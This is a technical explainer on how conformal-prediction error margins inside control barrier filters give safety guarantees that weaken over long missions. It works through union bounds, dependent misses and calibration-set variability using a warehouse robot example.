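# How Safety Guarantees Decay When Error Bounds Hold Only With a Set Probability at Each Step

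## Safe sets, barrier conditions and conformal error bounds

Safety-critical control is the branch of control engineering that deals with machines that must never enter certain states. For example, a warehouse robot must not touch a shelf, and a car must not hit the one ahead. In the classical approach, an engineer who has a model of the machine and a bound on the model's error can design a controller that provably keeps the machine out of the forbidden states for as long as it runs. Engineers now often learn the model from data instead of deriving it from physics. A learned model may be more accurate, but it comes with no bound on its error. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can produce a bound from a sample of the model's past errors. However, this bound holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%, each time the controller uses it, and a controller may use it ten times a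 second for hours.

### Safe sets and the barrier condition

A system's state x is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as positions and speeds. Engineers separate safe states from dangerous ones by picking a function h that measures the distance to danger. The safe set is the set of states x with h(x) ≥ 0. In robotics, h can be a literal distance. *Walking in Narrow Spaces* (2022), a paper on four-legged robots, gives the minimum distance between robot and obstacle as an example.

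Staying out of trouble at this moment is not enough. A car one metre from a wall at 60 km/h has not hit anything yet, but no driver can save it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, make the general point that some states satisfy every constraint and still lead to a violation that no action can prevent. What a designer wants is therefore forward invariance, the property that a system starting in the safe set stays in it at every later time. (For the car, h would have to depend on speed as well as distance.)

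Checking forward invariance directly would mean following every possible run of the system forever. The barrier condition replaces that with a test of a single step. If x_k is the state at step k, the condition is

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ a·h(x_k),

where the contraction factor a is a number from 0 to 1 that sets what share of the present safety distance must remain after one step. With a = 1 the system may never get closer to danger than it is now. With a = 0 it may go all the way to the edge in one step. A value such as 0.9 lets it use up a tenth of the remaining distance each time, so it may approach quickly from afar and only slowly from nearby. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, write α for this factor, and other papers write 1 − γ. Statisticians use α for an error probability, so the letter a avoids a clash.

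A safety filter, software that sits between the controller and the motors, can enforce the barrier condition. If the controller's proposed action satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest action that does. Formally, it minimises the squared difference between the proposed and applied actions, subject to the barrier condition.

Other safety filters include Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the largest possible safe set in advance, and predictive safety filters, which plan a backup route at every step. Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation needed for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A barrier filter needs little computation to run because it has only one constraint to check. However, a suitable h is hard to find for a complicated system, and the certified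 set is usually smaller than the largest possible one.

### A robot, an obstacle and a margin

Take a robot that makes 10 control steps a second and must not touch an obstacle. Let h_k be its distance from the obstacle at step k, and suppose that it moves slowly enough to stop or reverse within one step, so that distance alone can serve as h. Before each step a learned model predicts what the next distance would be under each action that the robot could take. Write p_{k+1} for that prediction and h_{k+1} for the distance that actually results. The model error is

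e_k = p_{k+1} − h_{k+1},

predicted minus true. A positive error is the dangerous kind, because the robot ends up closer to the obstacle than the model predicted. A negative error costs nothing in safety.

If the filter simply applied the barrier condition to the prediction, any positive error could break it. So the designer subtracts a margin q, the size of model error that the controller allows for, and the filter accepts only actions with

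p_{k+1} − q ≥ a·h_k.

This is the robust barrier condition. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, state it for systems where the error is a vector in the state, so the designer multiplies the margin by a Lipschitz constant, the most that h can change per unit of change in the state. The constant is unnecessary when the error is measured directly in metres of distance.

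Suppose a = 0.9 and q = 5 cm. At 2 m from the obstacle, the filter requires a predicted distance of at least 1.85 m, so the robot may plan to approach by at most 15 cm in a tenth of a second, or 1.5 m/s. At 1 m it may plan to approach by at most 5 cm. At 50 cm it may not plan to approach at all, and at 20 cm it must plan to back away by at least 3 cm. Approach stops at a distance of q/(1 − a), and doubling q doubles this distance. With a perfect model, a robot that starts further away would never come closer than 50 cm, so the margin leaves the last half metre unused.

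### The induction

Suppose that three things are true: the robot starts in the safe set, so h_0 ≥ 0; the filter can find an acceptable action at every step; and the error never exceeds the margin, so e_k ≤ q at every step. Then the robot never touches the obstacle. The proof takes two lines. By the definition of the error and the robust barrier condition,

h_{k+1} = p_{k+1} − e_k ≥ a·h_k + q − e_k ≥ a·h_k,

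where the last inequality uses e_k ≤ q. So if h_k ≥ a^k·h_0, then h_{k+1} ≥ a^{k+1}·h_0. The claim holds at k = 0, and therefore

h_k ≥ a^k·h_0 ≥ 0 for every k.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove the vector version by the same induction.

For a robot starting 2 m away, the bound guarantees a distance of at least about 70 cm after one second and about 1 cm after five. After a minute, the guaranteed distance is too small to measure, but it is still not negative, which is all that safety requires. The actual distance will usually be much larger, since the bound describes the case where the robot approaches as fast as the filter permits and the model errs by the full margin at every step.

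This argument involves neither probability nor the mission length T, the number of control steps that the safety claim covers. The same proof therefore applies to a one-minute mission of 600 steps and a one-hour mission of 36,000, and the guarantee does not weaken as the robot runs longer. Control theorists call this robust invariance. As Schoellig and colleagues define it, the system must stay in the set under all admissible disturbances, whereas stochastic invariance holds only in probability or in expectation. Like the safety claim of Cosner and colleagues, the induction covers only the sampling times, not what the robot does during the tenth of a second between them.

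The assumption that an acceptable action always exists is not very demanding for one obstacle. In the worst case, the robot is right at the obstacle's edge and must plan to retreat by q, here 5 cm, in one step. It can always do so if it can reverse at 0.5 m/s and has free space behind it. The assumption is more demanding in a corridor, where each wall has its own barrier condition. Adding the two conditions shows that both can hold only if the total clearance, left plus right, is at least 2q/(1 − a), here one metre. With less clearance, the filter has no acceptable action even when the robot stands still in the middle.

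For systems with limited actuators, the designer has to establish this premise separately. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, train a candidate h for systems with input limits and bounded disturbances, then run a verification algorithm that searches the whole region for states where the candidate fails. As a fallback, Cosner and colleagues mention letting the filter violate the condition by a small amount when it finds no acceptable action, and analysing the effect of the violation afterwards. The analysis below assumes that an acceptable action exists, so the safety guarantee depends only on whether e_k ≤ q.

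### Where the margin comes from

A learned model doesn't come with a known error bound q, so designers have traditionally assumed a worst case. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, object that engineers choose such bounds by rule of thumb and make them large to be safe, which makes the resulting controllers slow and overly cautious. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) makes a similar criticism of designing for the worst possible model mismatch. Some errors, such as Gaussian ones, have no upper limit, so no finite q can bound them.

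Another idea is to test the model, record its errors and use the largest one as q. This is better, but the next error may be larger than any recorded. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that data-driven bounds in general are often heuristic and too small. The designer needs a way to determine how likely the next error is to exceed a margin taken from past ones.

Split conformal prediction gives exactly that. "Split" refers to the data, which the designer divides into one part for training the model and another for measuring its errors. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the procedure, which for the robot goes as follows:

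1. Train the model on the training part and then freeze it.
2. Run the model on n held-out situations and record the n errors, predicted minus true distance.
3. Choose a miss rate α, the probability of a miss that the designer will tolerate at one step. A miss is a step at which the true error exceeds q.
4. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th as q. The brackets mean "round up".

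For example, with n = 199 and α = 0.05, q is the 190th smallest of the 199 errors. Suppose q is the 5 cm used above.

Textbook conformal prediction scores each prediction by the absolute size of its error, but the guarantee holds for any score. The signed error suits the robot better because only overpredicting a distance puts it at risk. Zhou and colleagues similarly use intervals that can extend further on one side of the prediction than the other, because a symmetric interval can be wider than the safety constraint needs, which makes the controller more cautious.

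Why does the recipe work? Put the new error together with the n old ones and rank all n + 1. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution, the new error is equally likely to hold any rank, so it is at most the m-th smallest old error with probability m/(n + 1). (This ignores ties, which need a little extra care.) Setting m = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ gives

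P(e ≤ q) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) presents this proof in much the same way. The proof requires no assumptions about the shape of the error distribution or about the model, which can be a neural network of any quality, although a bad model will have a large q.

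Angelopoulos and Bates also show that, without ties, the coverage probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 199 errors and α = 0.05, the coverage probability is 190/200, or exactly 95%. This matters a great deal for a long mission, because the conformal procedure sets q so that misses happen at very nearly the rate α, whereas a worst-case bound may be so generous that the error never reaches it in practice.

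### How many errors the calibration needs

The recipe breaks down when n is too small, because the list then has no ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th entry. For the entry to exist, (1 − α)(n + 1) must be at most n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A miss rate α of 5% requires the number of held-out errors, n, to be at least 19, 1% requires 99, and 0.1% requires 999. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calls a pair of n and α feasible when n meets this minimum. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, use a conformal margin inside a robust barrier condition and give the same minimum as (1 − α)/α. With fewer held-out errors, the procedure sets q to infinity, so the coverage guarantee holds trivially and the filter rejects every action.

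With exactly 19 errors and α = 0.05, q is the largest of the 19, and the next error exceeds it with probability 1/20. Without further assumptions, no finite margin drawn from those 19 errors can guarantee a lower miss rate, which explains the floor. A designer who wants a very small miss rate therefore needs a lot of data.

### What the coverage guarantee means

The 95% is marginal coverage, an average over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn and the situations the robot might meet. It does not guarantee 95% coverage for any particular calibration set or situation. The margin might cover 99% of steps on open floor and 80% beside a glass wall, and still average 95%.

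The average also depends on exchangeability, which robot data can easily violate. This robot can record 199 errors in about 20 seconds, but errors from neighbouring steps of one run tend to be similar, so the designer would do better to take one step from each of 199 separate runs. The filter can also break exchangeability, because it changes where the robot goes and therefore which errors its model makes.

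Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the model has the direction of motion backwards. The calibration runs are all safe because they apply a constant action that happens to move the system away from danger. With the resulting margin, the filter then requires an action that moves the system away from danger in the model but straight towards it in reality. Coverage drops to zero and every run leaves the safe set. In their simulated maze of 17 obstacles, a margin that they calibrated once and never updated covered the errors in 66.8% of runs, against a target of 90%, although no run hit an obstacle.

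Suppose that none of this goes wrong and that the errors at deployment are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. A designer can then hope for the kind of guarantee that Zhou and colleagues aim for, that at a given step the next state is in the safe set with probability at least 1 − α. But the induction needs e_k ≤ q at every step, and calibration ensures this only with probability 1 − α at each step. An hour of driving has 36,000 steps, and with α = 0.05, each has up to a 5% chance that the error exceeds q. The remaining question is how likely the robot is to stay safe for the whole hour.

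## Adding up the miss rate over a mission

If a mission contains no miss, then by the induction the robot stays in the safe set throughout, so the exit probability is at most the probability of at least one miss. The true exit probability can be much smaller, because a robot two metres from the obstacle may well stay in the safe set despite a miss, but per-step coverage alone is not enough to work out how much smaller.

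Suppose the designer lowers the miss rate α from 5% to 1%, which requires a larger margin q, and that the probability of a miss is then exactly 1% at every step. The constant 1% is a simplification, because a robot normally keeps one calibration set for the whole mission, and *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) notes that the true coverage for a given set is a draw from a Beta distribution.

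### The union bound

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Mathematicians call this the union bound, or Boole's inequality. Applied to the T possible misses of a mission, it gives

P(no miss in T steps) ≥ 1 − αT.

With a per-step miss rate of α = 0.01, the probability of no misses is at least 90% over 10 steps and 50% over 50 steps. This lower bound falls to zero at 100 steps, so the guarantee lasts less than 10 seconds.

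There is an upper limit too. A run with no miss has, in particular, no miss at its first step, which has probability 1 − α. So

max(0, 1 − αT) ≤ P(no miss in T steps) ≤ 1 − α.

This range is very wide, and narrowing it requires some information about how the misses at different steps depend on each other. Two imaginary warehouses show why.

In the first, the robot drives laps of 100 steps and starts each mission at a random point on the lap. Each lap includes one wet spot, which the robot crosses in a single step, and the model's error exceeds q only there. At any given step the robot has a 1 in 100 chance of being on the wet spot, so the miss rate α is 1%. The probability that it has crossed the spot is 50% after 50 steps and 100% after 100 steps. The probability of no miss in T steps is exactly max(0, 1 − αT).

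The second warehouse has no wet spot, but on one day in a hundred, condensation covers the whole floor and every step is a miss. On the other 99 days, no step is a miss. The miss rate at any given step of a randomly chosen day is again 1%, but here the robot has a 99% chance of getting through a whole day without a miss, however many steps the day has.

A designer who calibrates on one random step from each of many random days could record the same distribution of errors in both warehouses. The expected number of misses is also the same, αT, or 360 in an hour. In the first warehouse the misses are spread across every run, while in the second they all fall on a few days. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) explains that separate bounds for each step are not enough for a whole trajectory because prediction errors can be arbitrarily correlated across steps.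 *conformalForecast* (2026), a paper on a software package for forecasting time series, points out that neither per-step coverage nor a correct long-run miss frequency implies that a whole forecast path is covered at once.

Some designers of safety filters state the resulting linear growth openly. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, builds a filter for simulated driving that forecasts traffic conditions and then the clearance to other cars, m steps ahead. Let c be the probability that the conditions fall outside their forecast region, and p the probability, at any one step, that the clearance falls below its predicted lower limit. By the union bound, a block of m steps stays safe with probability at least 1 − c − mp. Applying it again over successive blocks, Tomashevskiy bounds the probability of any violation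 in T steps by

⌈T/m⌉·(c + mp).

With m = 10, c = 1% and p = 0.1%, for example, each block adds 2%, so the bound reaches 100% after 50 blocks and no longer guarantees anything. With longer blocks, c is added less often, but p is still added at every step. In a simulated merging task, the filter cut the measured collision rate from 17.5% to 0.2%, which the cumulative bound would not have predicted.

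### Independent misses

If the misses at different steps are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(no miss in T steps) = (1 − α)^T.

For α = 0.01, the probability of no miss is 0.366 after 100 steps, where the union bound has fallen to zero. The probability is about 0.0024 after one minute, or 600 steps, and around 10^−157 after an hour. The first miss comes on average at step 1/α = 100, and half of all runs have had one by step 69, about seven seconds in.

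The product (1 − α)^T can be a valid lower bound on the probability that all T steps succeed even if the errors are not independent. It is enough that each step's chance of success, given that all earlier steps succeeded, is at least 1 − α, because the chain rule of probability makes the exact probability the product of these conditional chances. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule to describe collisions along a planned path. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives its bound from a similar condition, which limits the failure probability at every state. With a limit of 10% and 20 steps, the probability of a safe trajectory is at least 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The union bound is uninformative here because it only limits the probability of failure to 20 × 10%, or 200%.

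Conformal calibration does not guarantee the same coverage at a step given that all earlier steps were free of misses. In the warehouse with the wet spot, a robot that has made 99 steps without a miss is certain to have one at the next step, although coverage at that step is still 99% on average over all runs. Multiplying the per-step coverage rates therefore relies on an assumption about the world, and the result can be too high or too low.

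Assuming that misses are independent is probably too pessimistic for most robots, because errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar and misses come in bursts. Suppose each second of driving has an independent 1% chance of being bad, and all 10 steps of a bad second are misses. The per-step miss rate is still 1%, but the chance of a minute with no miss is now 0.99^60, or 55%, instead of 0.24%. Over an hour it is 0.99^3600, again practically zero. These bursts make the decay ten times slower but don't stop it. For infinite missions, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) note in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that the probability of staying safe at every step is zero under mild assumptions on the system. This is one reason engineers who design for unlimited running time often limit the risk at each step instead.

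### Splitting the risk over the steps

A designer can also read the union bound backwards. To keep the probability of any miss in the mission below δ, it is enough to set

α = δ/T.

For an hour-long mission and δ = 1%, this gives α = 0.01/36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. The minimum number of held-out errors, 1/α − 1, is then about 3.6 million. A certificate that covers only one step, like the one in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), requires only 99 at the same 1% risk.

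In general, n is about T/δ, the number of steps in 1/δ missions. For this robot, that means 100 hours of driving, provided that every step counts as a separate data point. If errors at neighbouring steps are too similar for that and the designer takes one step per run, calibration needs 3.6 million runs, which would take almost seven years at a minute each. Calibrating on whole runs, with one score per run, avoids the division by T, as in *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026).

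Assuming that misses are independent hardly reduces the number of errors needed. Solving (1 − α)^36,000 = 0.99 gives α ≈ 2.79 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 2.78 × 10⁻⁷, so the number is still about 3.6 million. When the permitted risk is small, independent misses rarely occur twice in one run, so adding their probabilities barely overestimates the risk. The union bound would be too conservative only if misses came in bursts.

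The designer can split the risk unequally. De Groot and colleagues describe planners that move risk between steps while holding the total fixed, so that a step in a tight spot can have more and a step in open space less. This can make the robot's motion more efficient, but it can't lower the data requirement, because in any split at least one step gets δ/T or less, and the calibration set has to be large enough for that step.

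In theory, an unequal split can cover even an endless mission. If step k gets a risk of 6δ/(π²k²), the risks over infinitely many steps add up to δ. But later steps then need extremely small miss rates. With 3.6 million errors and δ = 1%, the margin becomes infinite after step 147, less than 15 seconds into the mission.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with a filter much like the one in the running example. Their robot learns by trial and error while the filter corrects its actions. With J barrier conditions to satisfy at once, they bound the probability of no miss from below by 1 − TJα. For 1,000 steps, two barriers and a total risk of 2%, α has to be 10⁻⁵. They had 2,000 calibration errors, and the formula asks for the 2,001st smallest, so the margin is infinite. They estimate that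 about 100,000 errors would be necessary. (They write that an infinite margin makes the constraint trivially satisfied, but in fact no action can satisfy it.)

Kushwaha and Biron therefore present their residuals as a check on calibration at single steps and make no certified claim about whole runs. They set the margin at the 95th percentile, where the union bound gives no guarantee after 20 steps, even with one barrier. Their simulated cart-pole, a cart balancing a pole, still finished training with no constraint violations. The model predicted the cart's motion very accurately, so the margin was tiny compared with the distance to the limit.

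### When the tails of the errors are known

The data requirement comes from making no assumption about the error distribution. If the designer knows how fast large errors become rare, a formula can replace the data.

Take errors that are sub-Gaussian, which means that they average zero and that large values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution of some standard deviation σ. For such errors, P(e > q) ≤ exp(−q²/(2σ²)). Setting the right-hand side to δ/T and solving for q gives

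q = σ·√(2 ln(T/δ)).

The mission length now appears inside a logarithm under a square root. The table compares the two cases for a total risk of 1%, with σ = 2 cm in the last column.

| Mission | Steps T | Miss rate δ/T | Held-out errors, no assumption on tails | Margin q, sub-Gaussian errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 1% | 99 | 6.1 cm |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.01% | 9,999 | 8.6 cm |
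| 1 minute | 600 | 0.0017% | 59,999 | 9.4 cm |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 million | 11.0 cm |
| 1 year | 315 million | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 32 billion | 13.9 cm |

Covering a year of continuous driving instead of a single step little more than doubles the margin. The distance at which the robot stops, q/(1 − a), grows in proportion, from 61 cm to 1.39 m when a = 0.9, but a robot could still operate with this margin.

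Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022), in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, put a margin of this form into a barrier condition. For a state with d variables, Gaussian noise of known size σ and a barrier function h with Lipschitz constant L, they subtract Lσ√(2d ln(Td/δ)) from the predicted h. Their proof uses the union bound over all T steps and all d variables to limit the probability that any noise value is too large. If none is, the usual induction shows that the robot stays in the safe set for the whole mission, so it does so with probability at least 1 − δ.

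The same growth appears when the noise accumulates over the run. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, study how far a noisy system strays from the path that it would follow without noise. A tube is a region around that path which contains the whole noisy trajectory with probability 1 − δ. At a single time, the radius of the region is

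√(v·(c₁d + c₂ ln(1/δ))),

where v measures the noise accumulated by that time and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Splitting the risk over T steps only changes ln(1/δ) to ln(T/δ), so the radius grows by a term of order √log T.

Liu and colleagues warn that even this growth can be conservative on long missions, and that the union bound fails in continuous time because there are infinitely many moments to add up. It can work well in discrete time. For one contractive system, in which the distance between nearby trajectories shrinks by 1% per step, splitting the risk over single steps gave a narrower tube than splitting it over longer blocks. They also used this kind of tube to control a simulated chain of masses and springs with a permitted risk of 0.2%, and all 3,000 runs satisfied the constraints. With an earlier tube, based on a cruder inequality, the controller had no feasible action for any permitted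 risk below 4%.

The designer of the warehouse robot could fit a normal distribution to the 199 errors and use the formula, but whether the resulting margin is large enough depends on errors that are not in the sample. If the probability of an error above q falls only as 1/q², q has to grow with √T, and an hour-long mission needs 190 times the one-step margin, compared with 1.8 times for sub-Gaussian errors. Starting from 6.1 cm, that is over 11 metres instead of 11 centimetres. Both distributions have the same 99th percentile, and a few hundred samples contain very little evidence about errors that occur one time in a million. Conformal prediction doesn't require guessing the distribution, but it can only return a margin that some recorded error has reached.

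### Checking more often

The number of steps T depends on how the engineer divides time. Suppose a faster computer lets the robot's filter run 100 times a second, and nothing else changes. An hour now has 360,000 steps. With α = 0.01, the union bound stops guaranteeing anything after one second instead of ten, and a 1% mission risk requires 36 million calibration errors.

Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, analysed this effect for planners that estimate the chance of a collision along a path by combining the collision probabilities at a number of points. The additive method sums these probabilities, as if collisions at different points were mutually exclusive. The multiplicative method multiplies the chances of avoiding a collision at each point, as if they were independent. With Gaussian noise, every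 point on a given path has a collision probability of at least some ε > 0. With k points, the additive estimate is therefore at least kε and the multiplicative estimate is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^k, so as k increases the first grows without limit and the second tends to 1, whatever the true risk. In two examples where the true collision probability was about 1%, both estimates were too high by hundreds of percent even with few points.

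The cause is again dependence between checks. A robot that is 1 cm off course now will be about 1 cm off course a hundredth of a second later, so the second check adds almost no new risk, but both methods count its risk in full. The additive estimate at least errs on the safe side when it combines the points. However, de Groot and colleagues note that a planner that overestimates risk may find no acceptable path, which makes the robot freeze.

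With a conformal margin, shorter steps do produce more misses. Calibration fixes the share of steps that are misses, so a filter recalibrated to 1% at 100 steps a second averages 3,600 misses an hour, up from 360 at 10 steps a second. But the model now predicts only a hundredth of a second ahead, so its errors, and the amounts by which they exceed the margin, will usually be smaller. The product αT counts misses regardless of their size, so a miss rate of 1% per step means little without the length of the step.

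Checking less often would lower the sum without making the robot any safer. At one step a second, an hour has only 3,600 steps, but the robot can hit something between two checks. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) notes that estimates combining separate points along a path ignore the intervals between them, so even the additive estimate can be lower than the true collision probability.

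## Misses that share one calibration set

In the examples so far, misses were dependent because of a wet spot, condensation, or slowly changing errors. Calibration also makes misses dependent, because the robot computes q once, from one set of n errors, and uses it at every step. If those errors happen to be small, q is too small and misses are frequent for the whole mission. If they happen to include a few very large ones, misses are rare throughout. As *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* points out, misses at different steps are therefore dependent even when the errors themselves are independent.

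The effect has an exact formula, but it requires a stronger assumption than coverage at a single step does. All n + T errors, from calibration and mission together, must be exchangeable. Independent errors from one fixed distribution satisfy this, but the errors in the two imaginary warehouses do not.

### The chance of an unbroken run

Let b = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, so that q is the b-th smallest calibration error. At the first step, the new error is at most q with probability b/(n + 1). Now suppose that the robot has made m steps without a miss. The next error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 + m ranks among the calibration errors, the m mission errors and itself, and the order of the earlier errors says nothing about that rank. So far b + m errors lie at or below q, namely b from calibration and all m from the mission. The new error therefore avoids a miss in b + m of the n + 1 +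 m cases:

P(no miss at the next step | m steps without a miss) = (b + m)/(n + 1 + m).

With n = 99 and α = 0.01, this probability is 99/100 at the first step, 199/200 after 100 clean steps and 699/700 after 600, because a clean record is evidence that q is larger than needed. A miss is evidence that q is too small, so a miss at the first step raises the chance of a miss at the second from 1/100 to 2/101.

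*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) uses a Pólya urn to describe the same process. The urn starts with b balls for "no miss" and g = n + 1 − b balls for "miss". After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same kind, so each outcome makes the same outcome more likely on the next draw.

Multiplying the conditional probabilities for m = 0, 1, …, T − 1 gives the chance of a whole mission without a miss. Most of the factors cancel, which leaves only g of them:

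P(no miss in T steps) = b/(b + T) × (b + 1)/(b + 1 + T) × … × n/(n + T).

When the mission length T is large, each factor shrinks like 1/T, so the product shrinks like 1/T^g, which is slower than the geometric decay of (1 − α)^T.

With n = 99 and α = 0.01, q is the largest calibration error, g is 1 and the formula simplifies to 99/(99 + T). This is because the mission has no miss exactly when the largest of all 99 + T errors is one of the 99 from calibration, and under exchangeability each of the 99 + T errors is equally likely to be the largest. Statisticians knew this problem long before conformal prediction. In *Recurrence of Extreme Observations*, Wilks asked how many further draws it takes to exceed the largest, or the r-th largest, value of a preliminary sample.

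The table gives the exact probabilities for α = 0.01, with independent misses for comparison.

| Held-out errors n | g | No miss in 100 steps | No miss in 600 steps | No miss in 36,000 steps | Mean step of first miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.0027 | infinite |
| 999 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.0089 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 111 |
| 9,999 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.0029 | 4 × 10⁻⁶⁷ | 101 |
| Independent misses | – | 0.37 | 0.0024 | 10⁻¹⁵⁷ | 100 |

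The mean step of the first miss is n/(g − 1), which is infinite when g = 1 because a few robots run for an extraordinarily long time before they miss. Even so, half of the robots with 99 calibration errors have had a miss by step 99, less than ten seconds in.

Every entry in the table is at least as high as the value for independent misses. Under full exchangeability, each conditional probability is at least 1 − α, so the chance of no miss is at least (1 − α)^T. Per-step coverage alone does not guarantee this bound.

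However, the exact formula hardly reduces the data a long mission requires. The safest margin the designer can take from n recorded errors is the largest of them, which holds for all T steps with probability n/(n + T). For a 99% probability over an hour, or 36,000 steps, n must be at least 99 × 36,000, about 3.56 million, while the union bound requires 3.6 million.

### One robot, one miss rate

The first row of the table looks strange. If the errors are independent, a robot with a fixed margin has the same chance of a miss at every step, so its chance of an unbroken run should fall geometrically, but 99/(99 + T) falls far more slowly. Collecting more calibration data also seems to make an unbroken run less likely.

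Both puzzles come from confusing one robot with an average over many. Once the designer has fixed q, the next error exceeds it with a fixed probability θ, the calibration-conditional miss rate. α limits only the average of θ over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) similarly describes coverage as varying between calibration draws but staying fixed after calibration. For one robot with independent errors, the chance of no miss over T steps decays geometrically, as (1 − θ)^T. The slower decay appears only after averaging (1 − θ)^T over the values of θ from different calibration sets.

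A robot's chance of going a minute without a miss is 55% if θ = 0.1%, 0.24% if θ = 1%, and about 1 in 200,000 if θ = 2%. If a thousand robots each have their own 99 calibration errors, on average 142 get through the minute without a miss, and most of those have unusually large margins. After an hour, about three still have no misses, and their θ is almost always a few in a hundred thousand or less.

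The unlucky robots offset this by having more misses. The expected number of misses in a minute is six for any n, but with 99 calibration errors the standard deviation is 6.4, compared with 2.4 for independent misses at a known rate of 1%. About 4.5% of the robots have 20 or more misses in their first minute, compared with about one in 200,000 if every robot had θ = 1%. The small calibration set therefore concentrates the misses in fewer robots without making the fleet any safer.

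If a manufacturer calibrates once and copies the same q to all thousand robots, they all share one draw of θ. The whole fleet then has a good margin or a bad one, so the 14% in the table is not the share of robots that will complete a clean minute.

### How far the true rate can be from the target

When the errors are independent and there are no ties, the true miss rate θ follows a Beta distribution with parameters g and b. Its mean is g/(n + 1), here exactly α, and its standard deviation is √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). For a 1% target, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point with 99 errors, 0.3 with 999 and 0.1 with 9,999. Averaging (1 − θ)^T over this distribution recovers the product formula. The number of misses in a mission of T steps follows the corresponding Beta-binomial distribution.

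The Beta law comes from a short counting argument. Pick a rate r, and let L be the level that errors exceed with probability r. The true miss rate is above r exactly when q is below L, and since q is the g-th largest calibration error, this happens when fewer than g of the n errors exceed L. The number that exceed L is binomial, so

P(θ > r) = P(Binomial(n, r) ≤ g − 1).

With 99 errors and a 1% target, the probability that the true miss rate is above r is (1 − r)^99. The true miss rate is therefore above 1% with probability 37%, above 2% with probability 14% and above 3% with probability 5%.

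Larger samples narrow the spread only slowly. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, calculate that with 500 calibration points and a 10% target, the true rate is above the target 48% of the time. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), where false alarm rates follow the same law, warns that a nominal 1% rate can still be above 1.5% with 1,600 calibration points. By the formula, the chance of this is about 3%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the distribution's tail determines how often a bad calibration occurs.

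Even a small deviation from the target coverage matters on a long mission because it compounds. Marques calculates that 1,806 calibration points keep coverage within one percentage point of a 95% target with 95% probability, which puts the miss rate between 4% and 6%. Over 100 steps, the chance of no miss is 1.7% at the lower rate and 0.2% at the higher one.

### Confidence in the calibration

A designer who will calibrate only once may want a guarantee about that one margin. The natural one is that, with probability at least 1 − β over the calibration draw, the true miss rate θ is at most r. Statisticians call a set with this guarantee a tolerance region, and machine learning researchers call the guarantee PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces the idea to a 1941 paper by Wilks.

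*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) showed that split conformal prediction already has this property for suitable pairs of r and β, and the binomial formula above is the exact condition. To get a stricter guarantee, the designer only has to choose a larger error as q. With 999 errors, the usual rule for a 1% miss rate takes the 10th largest, while 95% confidence that θ is at most 1% requires the 5th largest. Supporting this claim takes at least 299 errors, because 0.99^299 is just below 5%, and with exactly 299, q must be the largest.

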